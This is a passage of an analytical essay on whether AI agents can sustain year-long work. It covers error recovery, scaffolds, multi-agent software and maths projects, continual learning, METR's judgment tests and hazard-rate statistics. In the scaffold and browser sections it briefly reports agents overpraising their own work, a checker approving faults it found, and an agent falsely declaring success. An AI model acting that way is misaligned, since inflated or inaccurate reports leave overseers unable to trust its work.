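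Some evidence suggests that newer models are better at recovering from errors. On desktop tasks where all the models made errors, Duan and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 43.8% of its errors and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 64.4%. However, *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, discusses a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which they are especially bad at correcting unaided. If so, recovery could lag behind improvements in accuracy.

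Recovery also depends on the feedback an agent gets from its environment. Rahman and colleagues found that after a first mistake, agents still solved 72% of software tasks but only 19% of computer-use tasks. The software agents overlooked most of their mistakes, but failing tests caught many of them. The computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong but had no comparable way to confirm a fix. But agents don't always act on such feedback. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, a message or a tool's output had contradicted the mistaken belief before the run failed, but about seven times out of eight the agents did nothing about it.

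Sinha and colleagues found that models keeping a running total did better when the oldest turns dropped out of their history. This may not justify hiding past mistakes from agents in other tasks, because the running total had no outside world for a mistake to alter. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) froze agents partway through a planning task, just after a wrong entry had gone into the plan, and let GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 take over. These models got 66% of the remaining entries right when a note identified the error and gave the right value, compared with 51% when the note was uninformative. Rewriting the history as if the agent had entered the right value, while leaving the wrong one in the plan, lowered the share from 50% to 44%. An agent's rate of recovery therefore depends partly on whoever writes its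 records.

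## The view that long work can be divided and the organisation can supply continuity

If good records help an agent recover from its mistakes, they might also let one agent take over where another stopped. No single agent would then have to stay coherent for a year. Continuity would come from the people and software that divide the work, keep the records and check the results.

Cotra, who works at METR, made this argument in March 2026 by comparing tasks of different lengths. Debugging a failing test takes about an hour and would go badly if several people shared it, because each step depends on all the earlier ones. A simple browser game takes about a day. It has parts, such as the graphics and the rules of play, but work on one keeps forcing changes to the others, so one person can probably still finish it fastest. A month-long project often goes better if someone writes a design and splits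 the work into tickets. Teams nearly always split up projects that take years of work.

Few tasks seem to take a year in the way that fixing a simple bug takes an hour. Cotra suspected that many big software projects are really collections of tasks that each take a few weeks. A possible exception was a mathematician who struggles with one conjecture for a year. If an extreme version of Cotra's view is true, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on projects of any size. Manager agents would spend their week dividing up the work, other agents would do the pieces, and good records would mean that no agent had to understand the whole project.

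Cotra thought that this probably wouldn't fully work. People on a project benefit from a feel for the bigger picture that tickets don't fully capture. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that feel might take two months, in which case an 80-hour agent could do all the pieces but couldn't divide the project. But agents are cheap and patient, so they could keep far more thorough records than any human team would.

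One of Cotra's colleagues proposed measuring a task's difficulty by the calendar time a large team of people would need, rather than the time one person would need. The two are very similar for tasks of up to about 20 hours, but a project that takes one person a year might take a team six weeks. If team time is the better guide to how hard a task is for agents, their time horizons, measured by how long one person would take, should start to grow much faster once they reach work that a team can share.

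### How scaffolds carry work between sessions

Scaffolds for long projects usually assume that each new agent starts out knowing nothing about the work. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* set out a design in November 2025 that many later ones resemble. It works roughly like this:

1. In the first session, an agent turns a short request, such as "build a Slack clone", into a list of features. As AI Engineer (2026) describes, it also creates a progress file, a start-up script, a Git repository (which stores every saved version of the code) and a flag for each feature showing whether it passes its tests.
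2. A later session begins with an empty context window. The new agent reads the progress file and the history of saved changes to find out where things stand.
3. It works on one unfinished feature and runs the tests.
4. It saves the code, updates the notes and stops, and the next agent starts again from step 2.

The tests are there because notes can be wrong. If the progress file lists a feature as finished but its test fails, the next agent can discover the error in minutes. The Vending-Bench agents that wrongly believed their stock had arrived could also have checked, but their scaffold didn't require them to.

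After compaction the same agent carries on, whereas a fresh start hands the work to a new agent. Anthropic later reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early when it seemed to be running out of context, and that compaction wasn't enough to fix this. Starting a new agent with a handoff file worked better. Claude Opus 4.5 had much less of this problem, so Anthropic stopped using fresh starts. With Opus 4.6 it also stopped splitting the work into single features. Newer models could maintain some of the continuity that older ones had needed a scaffold to provide.

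The same engineering team found that agents praised their own mediocre work, so it had a separate agent check it. Before coding began, the builder and the checker agreed on criteria for finished work, including 27 for one stage of a video-game editor. A lone agent given the same request produced an editor whose games didn't respond to the controls. The version built with a separate checker was playable, though it cost over 20 times as much. The checker first needed several rounds of human tuning because it kept finding real faults and then justifying approval anyway.

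### A compiler, a browser and a database

The best-documented early success is a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents running Opus 4.6 wrote one from scratch in February 2026. The work took two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000. The compiler had 100,000 lines of code, could build the Linux kernel for three types of processor, and passed 99% of the tests in most of the suites Carlini tried. Even if all 16 agents ran around the clock, the average session lasted under three hours, so the project's continuity must have come mostly from its files.

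No agent was in charge. Each one claimed a task by writing a small file that stopped the others from taking it, did the work and merged it into the shared code. A fresh agent then replaced it. Agents usually took the next most obvious problem, which was easy to find while hundreds of separate tests were failing. But compiling the Linux kernel was one giant task, so every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes.

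Carlini helped the agents make progress again by using GCC, a long-established compiler. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random remainder with the agents' compiler. Any failure could then be traced to a small group of files, so each agent could work on a different bug. This gives some support to Cotra's reservation, because a person found the way to divide the hardest part of the job. Carlini also wrote that most of the human effort went into tests and other feedback for the agents.

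The project eventually stalled. New features and fixes often broke existing features, and Carlini tried hard to remove several remaining limitations but did not fully succeed. Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler system, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. According to Willison, in *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner likened it to a competent textbook implementation that a strong undergraduate team might write.

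A month earlier, Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, had tried a bigger project, in which its engineer Wilson Lin wanted agents to build a web browser. A single agent lost track of its task and kept declaring success when it was far from finished. Lin then let agents of equal rank claim tasks through a shared file. He writes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents failed to release their claims, 20 agents did about as much work as two or three, and none took responsibility for the hard problems.

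Separating planning from coding worked better. In the final design described in Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases*, a root planner is responsible for the whole goal and writes no code. It can hand parts of the goal to sub-planners, which can divide them further. Workers each do one task without talking to one another, then send the planner a note covering what they did, any concerns and where they departed from the plan. Lin did not require every saved change to be free of errors, because that requirement had brought the whole system to a halt. Agents kept introducing small errors, but others kept fixing them, so the error rate stayed low and steady.

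The browser project ran for about a week, with about 2,000 agents working at once at its peak. Lin told Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, that nobody could steer a run after it started, only stop it. The agents had the official web standards and could compare screenshots of their pages with correct ones. The browser could load Wikipedia, a little slowly and without JavaScript. Some of its faults came from the instructions. Agents told to implement the standards worked in depth on rarely used features. Lin hadn't ruled out using other people's code, so the agents used it for parts that Lin had wanted them to write.

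The best evidence that organisation affects results independently of the model comes from a follow-up experiment. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin compared an old and a new version of Cursor's scaffold, using the same models and time limit. Teams of agents had to rebuild the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual, and a hidden test suite measured the results. After four hours, teams using the new scaffold passed between 73% and 85% of the tests, compared with 11% to 77% for teams using the old one. All the teams using the new scaffold later reached 100%.

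With one model, Grok 4.5, Lin had to pause the old version before the end of its second hour. Its agents had made conflicting changes to the same files more than 70,000 times, and planners unaware of each other had created three separate packages for the same part of the database. The new version had fewer than a thousand conflicts in four hours. It kept shared records of design decisions, used a neutral agent to settle conflicts, and had agents write a short guide for their successors. The models were the same, so the difference must come from the organisation. But these runs lasted only hours, so they are little evidence of whether such a team could keep working together effectively for a year.

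### The Navier–Stokes proof

Agents can also divide mathematical research, though it looks harder to divide than software. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents, running an unreleased model, solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics in 88 hours. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The agents proved that a fluid starting at rest, pushed by a smooth outside force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. They sent one another 2.7 million messages. Another model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

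If all 10,000 agents ran throughout, they accumulated about a century of agent time in under four days. That casts some doubt on Cotra's suggestion that a hard conjecture might be a real year-long task. But much of the work may have been a search for an approach that worked rather than a division of labour. OpenAI gave groups of agents different versions of the problem and encouraged them to try different approaches, and only one group had to succeed.

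People also made several of the larger decisions. After nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without friction, OpenAI's researchers judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target, moved agents to it from other problems and gave them the new solution. Later they used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them among the groups, including the one that went on to find the proof.

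The agents also had a good starting point. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the proof relied heavily on a method developed by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Credit for the final step is contested. Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on closely related problems, has suggested that OpenAI may have benefited from unpublished work, but OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw it.

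### Work that no test can check

All these projects had a detailed specification or an answer that a computer could check. To see how much that helps, suppose a year's work of 2,000 hours consists of 25 pieces of 80 hours each, and an agent gets each piece right 80% of the time, independently of the others.

| How well bad pieces are caught | Chance that all 25 accepted pieces are right |
|---|---|
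| No checking | 0.4% |
| Checks catch nine in ten, and agents redo those pieces | 54% |
| Checks catch every one, and agents redo those pieces | 100% |

With perfect checks, the project takes about 31 attempts instead of 25. Checking lets a team throw away its bad attempts, so its results depend on something like pass@k rather than pass^k. An agent that is reliable over 80 hours is therefore enough for a year-long project only if its failures are very rare or something catches them.

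Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimated in spring 2026 that agents' 50% horizons were about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas than on METR's tasks. On such tasks, an agent can write its own tests and keep improving the program until it passes them, so an occasional bad decision does little harm. The post attributes most of the gap to the kind of task and less to better scaffolds.

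MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs without seeing the source code, shows the same strength. Epoch AI, which developed it with METR, reported that Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and $251 to rebuild a genetics toolkit that would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks. The model may have seen the original code in training, although models also rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorised. Even with precise specifications, models did not always succeed. Opus 4.7 led the early results with 56%, and The Decoder noted that every model failed on the most complex programs.

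A reply to the Redwood post suggested another way to define a horizon for divided work. Suppose a project has an unlimited supply of people, but each of them leaves for good after a fixed number of hours. The horizon is the shortest stint that would still let the project succeed. Stints of a few days might be enough for rebuilding a program that has good tests, because a newcomer can pick a failing test, fix it and leave.

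Much of a shop could run on short stints too. Cashiers change over every few hours, and a new one doesn't need to know last month's sales. But a shop's state also includes what customers think of it, promises made over the phone, and how patient a supplier will be after two late payments. A new agent can't check any of these by running a test. If it raises prices too far, the harm may show up months later, when several other things could explain it. The shop also can't undo a broken promise the way a software team can restore yesterday's version of the code.

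Businesses write a lot down, and agents could record every call and promise. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes persistent workspaces, with files, calendars and databases that outlast any one session, as part of what would turn chatbots into colleagues. Better records would help a great deal with promises but less with reputation, which exists mainly in other people's heads.

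Records also aren't enough to decide what to do next. Carlini's agents could get their tasks from failing tests, and Lin's planners could get theirs from the web standards, but a department manager isn't given such a list. When Lin's instructions left priorities open, the agents chose obscure features. A business that did the equivalent could fail even if it completed every ticket on time.

The manager's work is therefore probably the hardest part to divide. One could test this by running the same simulated business twice, once with a single manager agent throughout and once with a fresh manager each week working only from the records. If the weekly managers did just as well, Cotra's argument would extend to at least some open-ended roles. If they did worse despite thorough records, the long-serving manager must have gained something from the job that was not in the records.

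## The view that agents lack judgment and learning on the job

On the fourth view, a long-serving manager gains skill. Agents may now stay on task for months, but they don't get better at the work over that time. They also choose badly when prompt feedback on their choices is unavailable.

In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel argued that AI models don't learn on the job as people do. He had spent over a hundred hours building small tools to help produce the podcast, including ones to tidy transcripts and pick out clips to post. The tasks were short, self-contained and made up entirely of language, yet he rated the models five out of ten at them. A new human editor might do no better in the first week, but editors improve as they notice small things, find out what the audience likes and take in months of corrections. Patel thought this ability to learn mattered more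 than their raw intelligence.

A language model can't learn on the job, because using it doesn't change its parameters, the numbers that store what it learned in training. It starts every session with the abilities it had at release. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning. Patel thought large companies had not rebuilt their work around AI because models lacked abilities like this one, not because management was stodgy.

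He argued that written instructions are a poor substitute, and compared them to teaching the saxophone through notes. A student gets one try and has to leave at the first mistake. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and a second student, who has never held a saxophone, reads the notes and attempts a Charlie Parker solo. No notes would be good enough for this to work. The comparison is a little unfair, since playing an instrument is a physical skill and a lot of office work is already done through text.

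Patel's own experience suggests a narrower problem. When he wrote essays with a model, its first few paragraphs were bad, but once it had his rewrites, it began to make good suggestions. The improvement was lost when the session ended. So models can learn from corrections that are still in their context, but they lack a way to keep what they have learned.

### Notes, long contexts and retraining

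If the problem is keeping what a model learns, better storage might be enough. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, argued in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that a model is much better placed than the saxophone student. It can consult millions of tokens of notes, write its own tools and hand parts of the work to other copies, and the user can restart it from the same state as many times as necessary. Mowshowitz added that once he has worked out how to get AI to do something, "that's it, it's done." Every later copy can reuse instructions that work, whereas a trained employee may leave.

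A rough calculation supports this reply. A context window of a million tokens holds about 750,000 words. If a job produces 10,000 words of messages and documents a day, the window could hold 75 working days of them, or more than three months. But models often do worse when their windows are very full, and much of what an editor learns in three months never appears in a message. Summaries also leave out useful information. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would sometimes undo an improvement they had worked hard on together because the summary of their earlier work had omitted the reason for it.

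In *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI*, Miessler called Patel's trouble a "Skill Issue". He argued that such limits exist only for people who aren't making full use of the technology, and that a hundred hours of tinkering would not teach anyone to do that. He may be right about the tools, but if a person has to spend hundreds of hours finding out how an agent should do the job, the person is still doing much of the learning on the job.

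Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, two Anthropic researchers, by contrast, told Patel on his podcast that AI could automate white-collar work within about five years even if AI progress stalled, because companies could collect data on each kind of task and train models on it. AI companies have since done a lot of this. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a supply chain of firms that build practice environments where AI models learn to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel.

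Patel took this as a sign that the companies did not expect agents to learn on the job soon. He argued that the rehearsal would be pointless if agents were about to gain that ability, since people don't need a special training phase for every piece of software they might use. He also thought that many skills were too local for anyone to build training environments for them. A biologist, for example, might have to recognise a certain kind of cell on slides prepared in one particular laboratory's way.

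This leaves out a mixed strategy, in which a company trains its model on Excel, which millions of customers use, and relies on notes for whatever is peculiar to one office. Neither method works well for a skill that is both peculiar to one workplace and hard to put into words, such as telling which customer's silence means trouble. Patel and his critics disagree mainly about how much of an ordinary job consists of such skills.

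Patel expected continual learning to improve gradually. In December 2025 he predicted on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that AI companies would probably release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, and that it would be real progress. But he thought that learning as well as people do might take another five to ten years. He compared this to learning from examples in the context window, which GPT-3 could already do in 2020 and which still has plenty of room to improve.

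### METR's tests of judgment

Judgment, the ability to choose well before the results are known, is separate from learning. An agent could judge well on its first day and never improve, or start badly and learn fast. A single attempt can test judgment, so METR's tests are evidence about judgment but provide little evidence on whether Patel is right about learning.

METR noticed this weakness before it published its main results. Its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, found that agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, but were significantly weaker on tasks that required strategic judgment. Part of the evidence came from eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight.

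In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that none of the public models METR had previously tested could solve. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. Although this is only one task, the results match this view's prediction that an agent will do difficult work well but use poor judgment in directing it.

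In November, METR published a larger set of results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, including some that depend on judgment and matter for automating AI research. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models graded philosophical arguments.

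*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that models graded the arguments less well than people did. METR rated the evaluation designs of a year earlier "clearly below the bar", but rated those of the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". Over the same period, the time horizons METR measured on tasks that a computer can check kept growing exponentially.

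Calling a design borderline above the bar but not useful sounds contradictory, unless METR's bar is lower than usefulness. For example, a design might be sound but not worth a researcher's time to run. It would also help to know how many human researchers' first drafts the same staff would call useful, since most people's ideas for experiments aren't worth running either. The argument-grading test is easier to interpret because people took it too. But the standard is presumably other people's ratings, so a model with good but unusual opinions would score badly.

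In September, before Opus 5.5 came out, METR (2026) tested the model on five tasks. One used similar material, a dataset of rated conceptual arguments. Another was the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. Speedrun results can be compared by timing the training and measuring the trained model's performance.

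METR (2026) judged the next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, a substantial step above an earlier Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, on verifiable tasks, mainly because it did very well on the speedrun. METR still thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but expressed some uncertainty. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summaries for both Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 before publication, although METR approved the final text.

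These results can't yet show whether judgment is improving more slowly than coding or started from a lower level. If it only started lower, agents may reach a useful standard within a few years at their current rate of improvement. Matt Putz, who worked on the November study, expects that trends will remain difficult to establish on tasks that are hard to verify. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the move towards more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work, but said a fuller understanding would take much more research.

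### The explanation from slow feedback

The usual explanation for the gap is how AI companies train their models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program or a person scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This suits coding and mathematics, because a computer can check the answer in seconds. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was right. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that most benchmarks, including METR's, also use tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify, so models tend to be trained and tested on the same kind of work.

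Slow tasks provide far fewer scores to learn from. A run of the original Vending-Bench took five to ten hours and produced one score. In that time, a model could try a five-minute coding problem 60 to 120 times and get a score for each attempt. The Vending-Bench score also doesn't show which messages made or lost money, whereas a failing software test often points to the faulty function.

Chance makes matters worse. Imagine a shopkeeper who wants to know which of two prices earns more, and tries each for n days. If daily profit varies with a standard deviation of σ, and the better price earns δ more per day on average, the standard error of the measured difference is σ√(2/n). A common rule of thumb is to trust a difference that is at least twice its standard error. For the true difference to be that large,

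n = 8σ² / δ²

With a standard deviation of $30 and a true difference of $10 a day, the shopkeeper needs 72 days at each price, or nearly five months in all. If the difference is only $5 a day, the trial takes over a year and a half, and by then the customers and the competition will have changed.

People also get slow feedback, but a good shopkeeper watches customers' faces, looks at what the shop across the road charges and draws on earlier jobs instead of running a five-month trial. Slow feedback therefore can't be the whole reason that agents judge worse than people. It explains the gap only if skills learned on quickly checked tasks also carry over poorly to other work. How far they carry over is an open question, though the improvement in evaluation design between 2025 and 2026 suggests that some of them might.

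It may also be easier to train a model to run a business than the explanation implies, because a simulation can cover a year of business in a few hours. Lukas Petersson suggested that Claude Opus 4.8 did badly because Anthropic had dropped some of its business training, which makes sense only if such training works. But the realism of the simulation limits what a model can learn. If the simulated customers respond to prices by a formula, the model will learn the formula but not how a real customer behaves after a broken promise.

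Choosing what to research is harder to simulate because nobody knows in advance which directions will succeed. People still chose what to research in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project.

### Orderly conduct with flat results

An agent that can't learn should fail differently from one that loses coherence. In the first Vending-Bench study, incoherent agents lost track of their stock or abandoned the business. An agent that only fails to learn would keep accurate accounts, answer its emails and fill the machine on time, but it would earn about as much in its twelfth month as in its second. By the twelfth month, a person would have dropped the snacks that nobody buys and found a cheaper supplier.

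| What the agent lacks | Conduct | Monthly profit |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Contradicts its own records or stops working | Falls, sometimes to nothing |
| Reliability at each step | Orderly except for occasional slips | Steady until a slip goes unrepaired |
| Judgment | Orderly | Low from the start |
| Learning on the job | Orderly | Acceptable at first, then flat while a person's would rise |

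The last two rows are hard to tell apart from the final balance alone. In year-long simulations, agents still earn less than good human players could, and either poor judgment or a failure to learn would produce that gap. Monthly profits would be more informative, but they can also mislead. Flat profits might mean that the agent learned everything there was to learn in the first two weeks, and a worsening market could hide improvement.

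Comparing agents at the same moment in the same business would avoid both problems. Andon Labs could use its copying tool to continue a run from the six-month mark in two ways. In some copies the agent would keep its notes and history, and in others a fresh agent would get only the current stock, cash, prices and outstanding orders. If the experienced agents then earned no more than the fresh ones, they would have learned nothing of value in those six months. Claude Opus 4.6 would probably have had at least a small advantage from experience, because it reread its notes on suppliers.

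## Whether the risk of failure changes as the work goes on

An agent that learned on the job should become less likely to fail as the months pass. If long jobs fail only because small, independent errors compound, the hazard rate is constant, and an agent is as likely to fail on its hundredth day as on its first. The hazard rate rises if agents gradually lose track of what they are doing. It falls if agents get better at recovering from mistakes, or if less reliable agents fail early and only the more reliable ones remain.

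If the risk of failure stays constant as the work goes on, replacing a working agent with a fresh copy doesn't change that risk. If the risk rises, the owner should replace agents regularly. If it falls, the owner should keep a working agent for as long as possible.

### The Weibull curve

The simplest way to let the hazard change is to add one parameter to the exponential curve. This gives the Weibull survival function, which engineers often use for the lifetimes of machine parts:

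S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

S(t) is the chance of reaching time t without failing. The scale, λ, is the time by which survival has dropped to 37%, so doubling λ doubles every horizon. The shape, k, controls how the hazard changes:

h(t) = (k/λ) × (t/λ)^(k−1)

When k is 1, the last factor is always 1, and the curve is the half-life model from earlier. The hazard rises over time when k is above 1, as it does for a part that wears out, and falls when k is below 1. At a k of 0.6, the hazard drops by about a quarter each time the elapsed time doubles.

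Gus Hamilton fitted this curve to METR's data in January 2026. Ord reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that k was below 1 for every model and mostly around 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for the people METR had timed. Newer models had a better λ but about the same k, so their horizons had grown without the curve changing shape.

Ord gave up the constant hazard because k was significantly below 1 for every model. He didn't base this on the better fit, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

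The value of k matters most far from the 50% horizon. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours:

| k | Hazard | Success on a 4-hour task | Success on a 64-hour task | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Rises | 92% | 0.4% | 57 minutes |
| 1 | Constant | 84% | 6% | 14 minutes |
| 0.6 | Falls | 74% | 20% | 50 seconds |
| 0.37 | Falls faster | 66% | 31% | 0.6 seconds |

A falling hazard makes the agent better at very long tasks and worse at short ones. Some of these figures go well beyond the data. In its March note on modelling choices, METR said its tasks run from one second to just over 20 hours, so none is as long as 64 hours or as short as 0.6 seconds.

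METR's own curve, the log-logistic, fits slightly better than the Weibull, and the two differ sharply for short tasks. Ord notes that the log-logistic gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long as the Weibull's. He slightly favours the Weibull because it seemed more plausible to him before he saw any data, but he concludes that nobody really knows the 99% horizons.

METR compared about a dozen curves by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and testing how well each curve predicted the results for that family. The Weibull did about as well as METR's usual curve. A version of the usual curve with the same slope for every model did best, which suggests that most of the apparent differences in shape between models are noise. Ord expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a k closer to the human value, because its 50% horizon was excellent but its 80% horizon was ordinary. He was puzzled that the estimate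 was much like that of other models, but such noise may explain the result.

### Short tasks and long tasks are different tasks

The biggest problem with this analysis is that METR's success curves show whether each attempt succeeded, but not when a failed run went wrong. Because t is the time the task takes a person, k describes how success differs between short and long tasks. Reading k as a change in risk during a run requires assuming that a 16-hour task is like an 8-hour task followed by 8 more hours of the same kind of work.

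Differences in difficulty can make the hazard seem to fall when it doesn't. Suppose that, at every length, half the tasks are easy for an agent and half are hard. The agent has a half-life of 100 hours on easy tasks and one hour on hard ones, and the hazard within each kind never changes. Plotted together, the results would show a 25% chance of failing in the first hour, 4% in the fifth and under 1% in the seventeenth. The chance falls because few attempts at hard tasks last that long, not because the agent becomes more reliable. If the hard tasks were impossible, the effect would be the same but faster.

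METR's results contain a mix of this kind. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR reports that it always solved around a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been a coin toss, all six runs would have agreed on only about 3% of these tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found high agreement between runs across the models METR tested, which also suggests such a mix.

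Errors in the task lengths probably lower k too. METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings are within about a factor of three of a task's true length. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR had no usable human timing for 29% of tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead. These errors can give tasks of different true lengths similar recorded lengths, which flattens the curve.

The human k of 0.37 is even harder to interpret because it also pools people of different skill, which could account for some of the gap between 0.37 and 0.6.

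Zhao has shown that if a Weibull curve across tasks has a k of 0.6, the k within each task could be 0.6 or any higher number, including one above 1. In one of Zhao's simulations, every task had a constant hazard and only the difficulty varied, yet the fitted k was 0.53, lower than the typical value that convinced Ord. The log-logistic curve has the same limitation. When the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less, a mix of tasks with constant hazards could have produced the whole curve. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was typically about a fifth of the 50% horizon.

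### What repeated runs add

Running the same task several times gives some of the missing information. If an agent's total hazard over a task is H, its chance of success is e^(−H). Two independent runs both succeed with probability e^(−2H), so requiring both to succeed has the same effect as doubling the total hazard.

If the hazard is constant, doubling the length of the task also doubles the total. The chance of two successes on a one-hour task (pass^2) should then equal the chance of one success on a two-hour task. If the hazard falls, the longer task has to be more than twice as long to match, and if the hazard rises, less than twice. In general, the ratio is 2^(1/k):

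| k | Task length at which one success is as likely as two on a one-hour task |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3.2 hours |
| 1 | 2 hours |
| 2 | 1.4 hours |

If the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, it doesn't bias this comparison, because it affects both sides equally.

Zhao applied the method to METR's public data and found no good evidence of a falling hazard for any model. For the ten strongest models in the newer of METR's two datasets, the median estimate corresponds to a k of about 1.9, which would mean a rising hazard. In the older dataset, the results for the five strongest models all pointed clearly to a rising hazard, even when Zhao compared only runs launched at different times, to avoid faults that affect a whole batch. But when Zhao used only tasks with real human timings, the newer data no longer ruled out a constant hazard for any of the ten strongest models.

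A k above 1 in this analysis doesn't have to mean that agents get worse as they work. An agent that always solved some tasks and never solved the others would be exactly as likely to succeed twice as once, so the estimate of k would be infinite even if the agent never got worse during a run. GPT-5 behaved this way on about two thirds of the tasks near its horizon. Zhao accepts that the result could mean either that risk rises during a run or that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people. The repeated runs are therefore evidence against a falling hazard, but much weaker evidence for a rising one.

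### Measuring time to failure

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by watching agents work and recording when they fail. They first have to decide what counts as a failure. In a shop, a failure might be a missed payment or a day when the shelves are empty while stock sits in storage. Researchers can then measure the time to first failure and, if the agent can carry on afterwards, the time between failures.

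Some runs will end before the agent fails, because the trial is over or the owner needs the agent elsewhere. Statisticians call these runs censored. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use for patients who leave a study, counts each run for as long as it lasted. At each failure, it multiplies the survival estimate by the share of agents still running that did not fail at that point.

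Suppose five agents each start running a shop. One fails on day 6, the owner withdraws another on day 10, a third fails on day 15, and the other two are still working on day 30.

| Day | What happens | Agents at risk | Share that get through | Estimated survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | One fails | 5 | 4/5 | 80% |
| 10 | One is withdrawn | 4 | 4/4 | 80% |
| 15 | One fails | 3 | 2/3 | 53% |
| 30 | The trial ends | 2 | 2/2 | 53% |

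The estimated chance of lasting 30 days is 53%. Counting the withdrawn agent as a success would have given 60%, and counting it as a failure would have given 40%. The method assumes that the withdrawal was unrelated to how well the agent was doing. If the owner withdrew it because its accounts were getting confused, the estimate is too high.

Five agents are also far too few. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026), a study of whether agents will wait for a larger reward, calculates its uncertainty with Greenwood's formula. For d failures among n agents at risk, the standard error is

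S × √(sum of d / (n(n − d)))

In the example this is 0.53 × √(1/20 + 1/6), or about 0.25. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 100%.

The original Vending-Bench figures for the day on which sales stopped did not account for censoring, where a run ends while sales are still going. Backlund and Petersson list GPT-4o mini at 71 days and the human player at 67, which makes the model look slightly more durable. But the human was still selling when the session ended, whereas GPT-4o mini stopped, on average, about three quarters of the way through its runs. They also noticed that all the models seemed to use their tools much less after about day 120. This could be a sign of gradual decline, although by then the averages came from fewer runs.

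### Studies of risk within a run

Several studies have used short, artificial tasks to control how hard each step is. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had five models, including GPT-5, repeat one simple operation many times in a single answer. The three tasks were moving every letter in a string one place along the alphabet, adding long numbers, and multiplying strings of symbols from quantum mechanics.

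In all 19 combinations of model and task, the share of perfect answers fell faster as the strings got longer than it would have if errors were independent and occurred at a constant rate. In 14 of them, the best-fitting curve was the Weibull with k above 1, which the researchers call a stretched exponential.

Because the operation stays the same, this experiment is better evidence of a rising hazard than METR's curves. But it compares short strings with long ones, so it doesn't show whether a model gets the late letters in a string wrong more often than the early ones. A model might handle every letter less accurately when it has 300 to do.

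In either case, dividing the work helped. When Hou and colleagues split the symbol strings in two, the length at which Gemini 2.5 Pro got half its answers right rose from about 80 symbols to 136. Splitting them in three raised it to 155. If the risk of failure had stayed constant as the work went on, splitting the strings would not have helped.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* measured the hazard at each step of a run. Qwen3-8B, a small model that answered without reasoning first, went through 400 records one at a time. For each record, it updated a counter, added two numbers and checked whether the record had come up before. Its chance of a first mistake in spotting repeats rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. Over the same steps, it made no mistakes with the counter, and its chance of a first mistake in addition showed no clear change.

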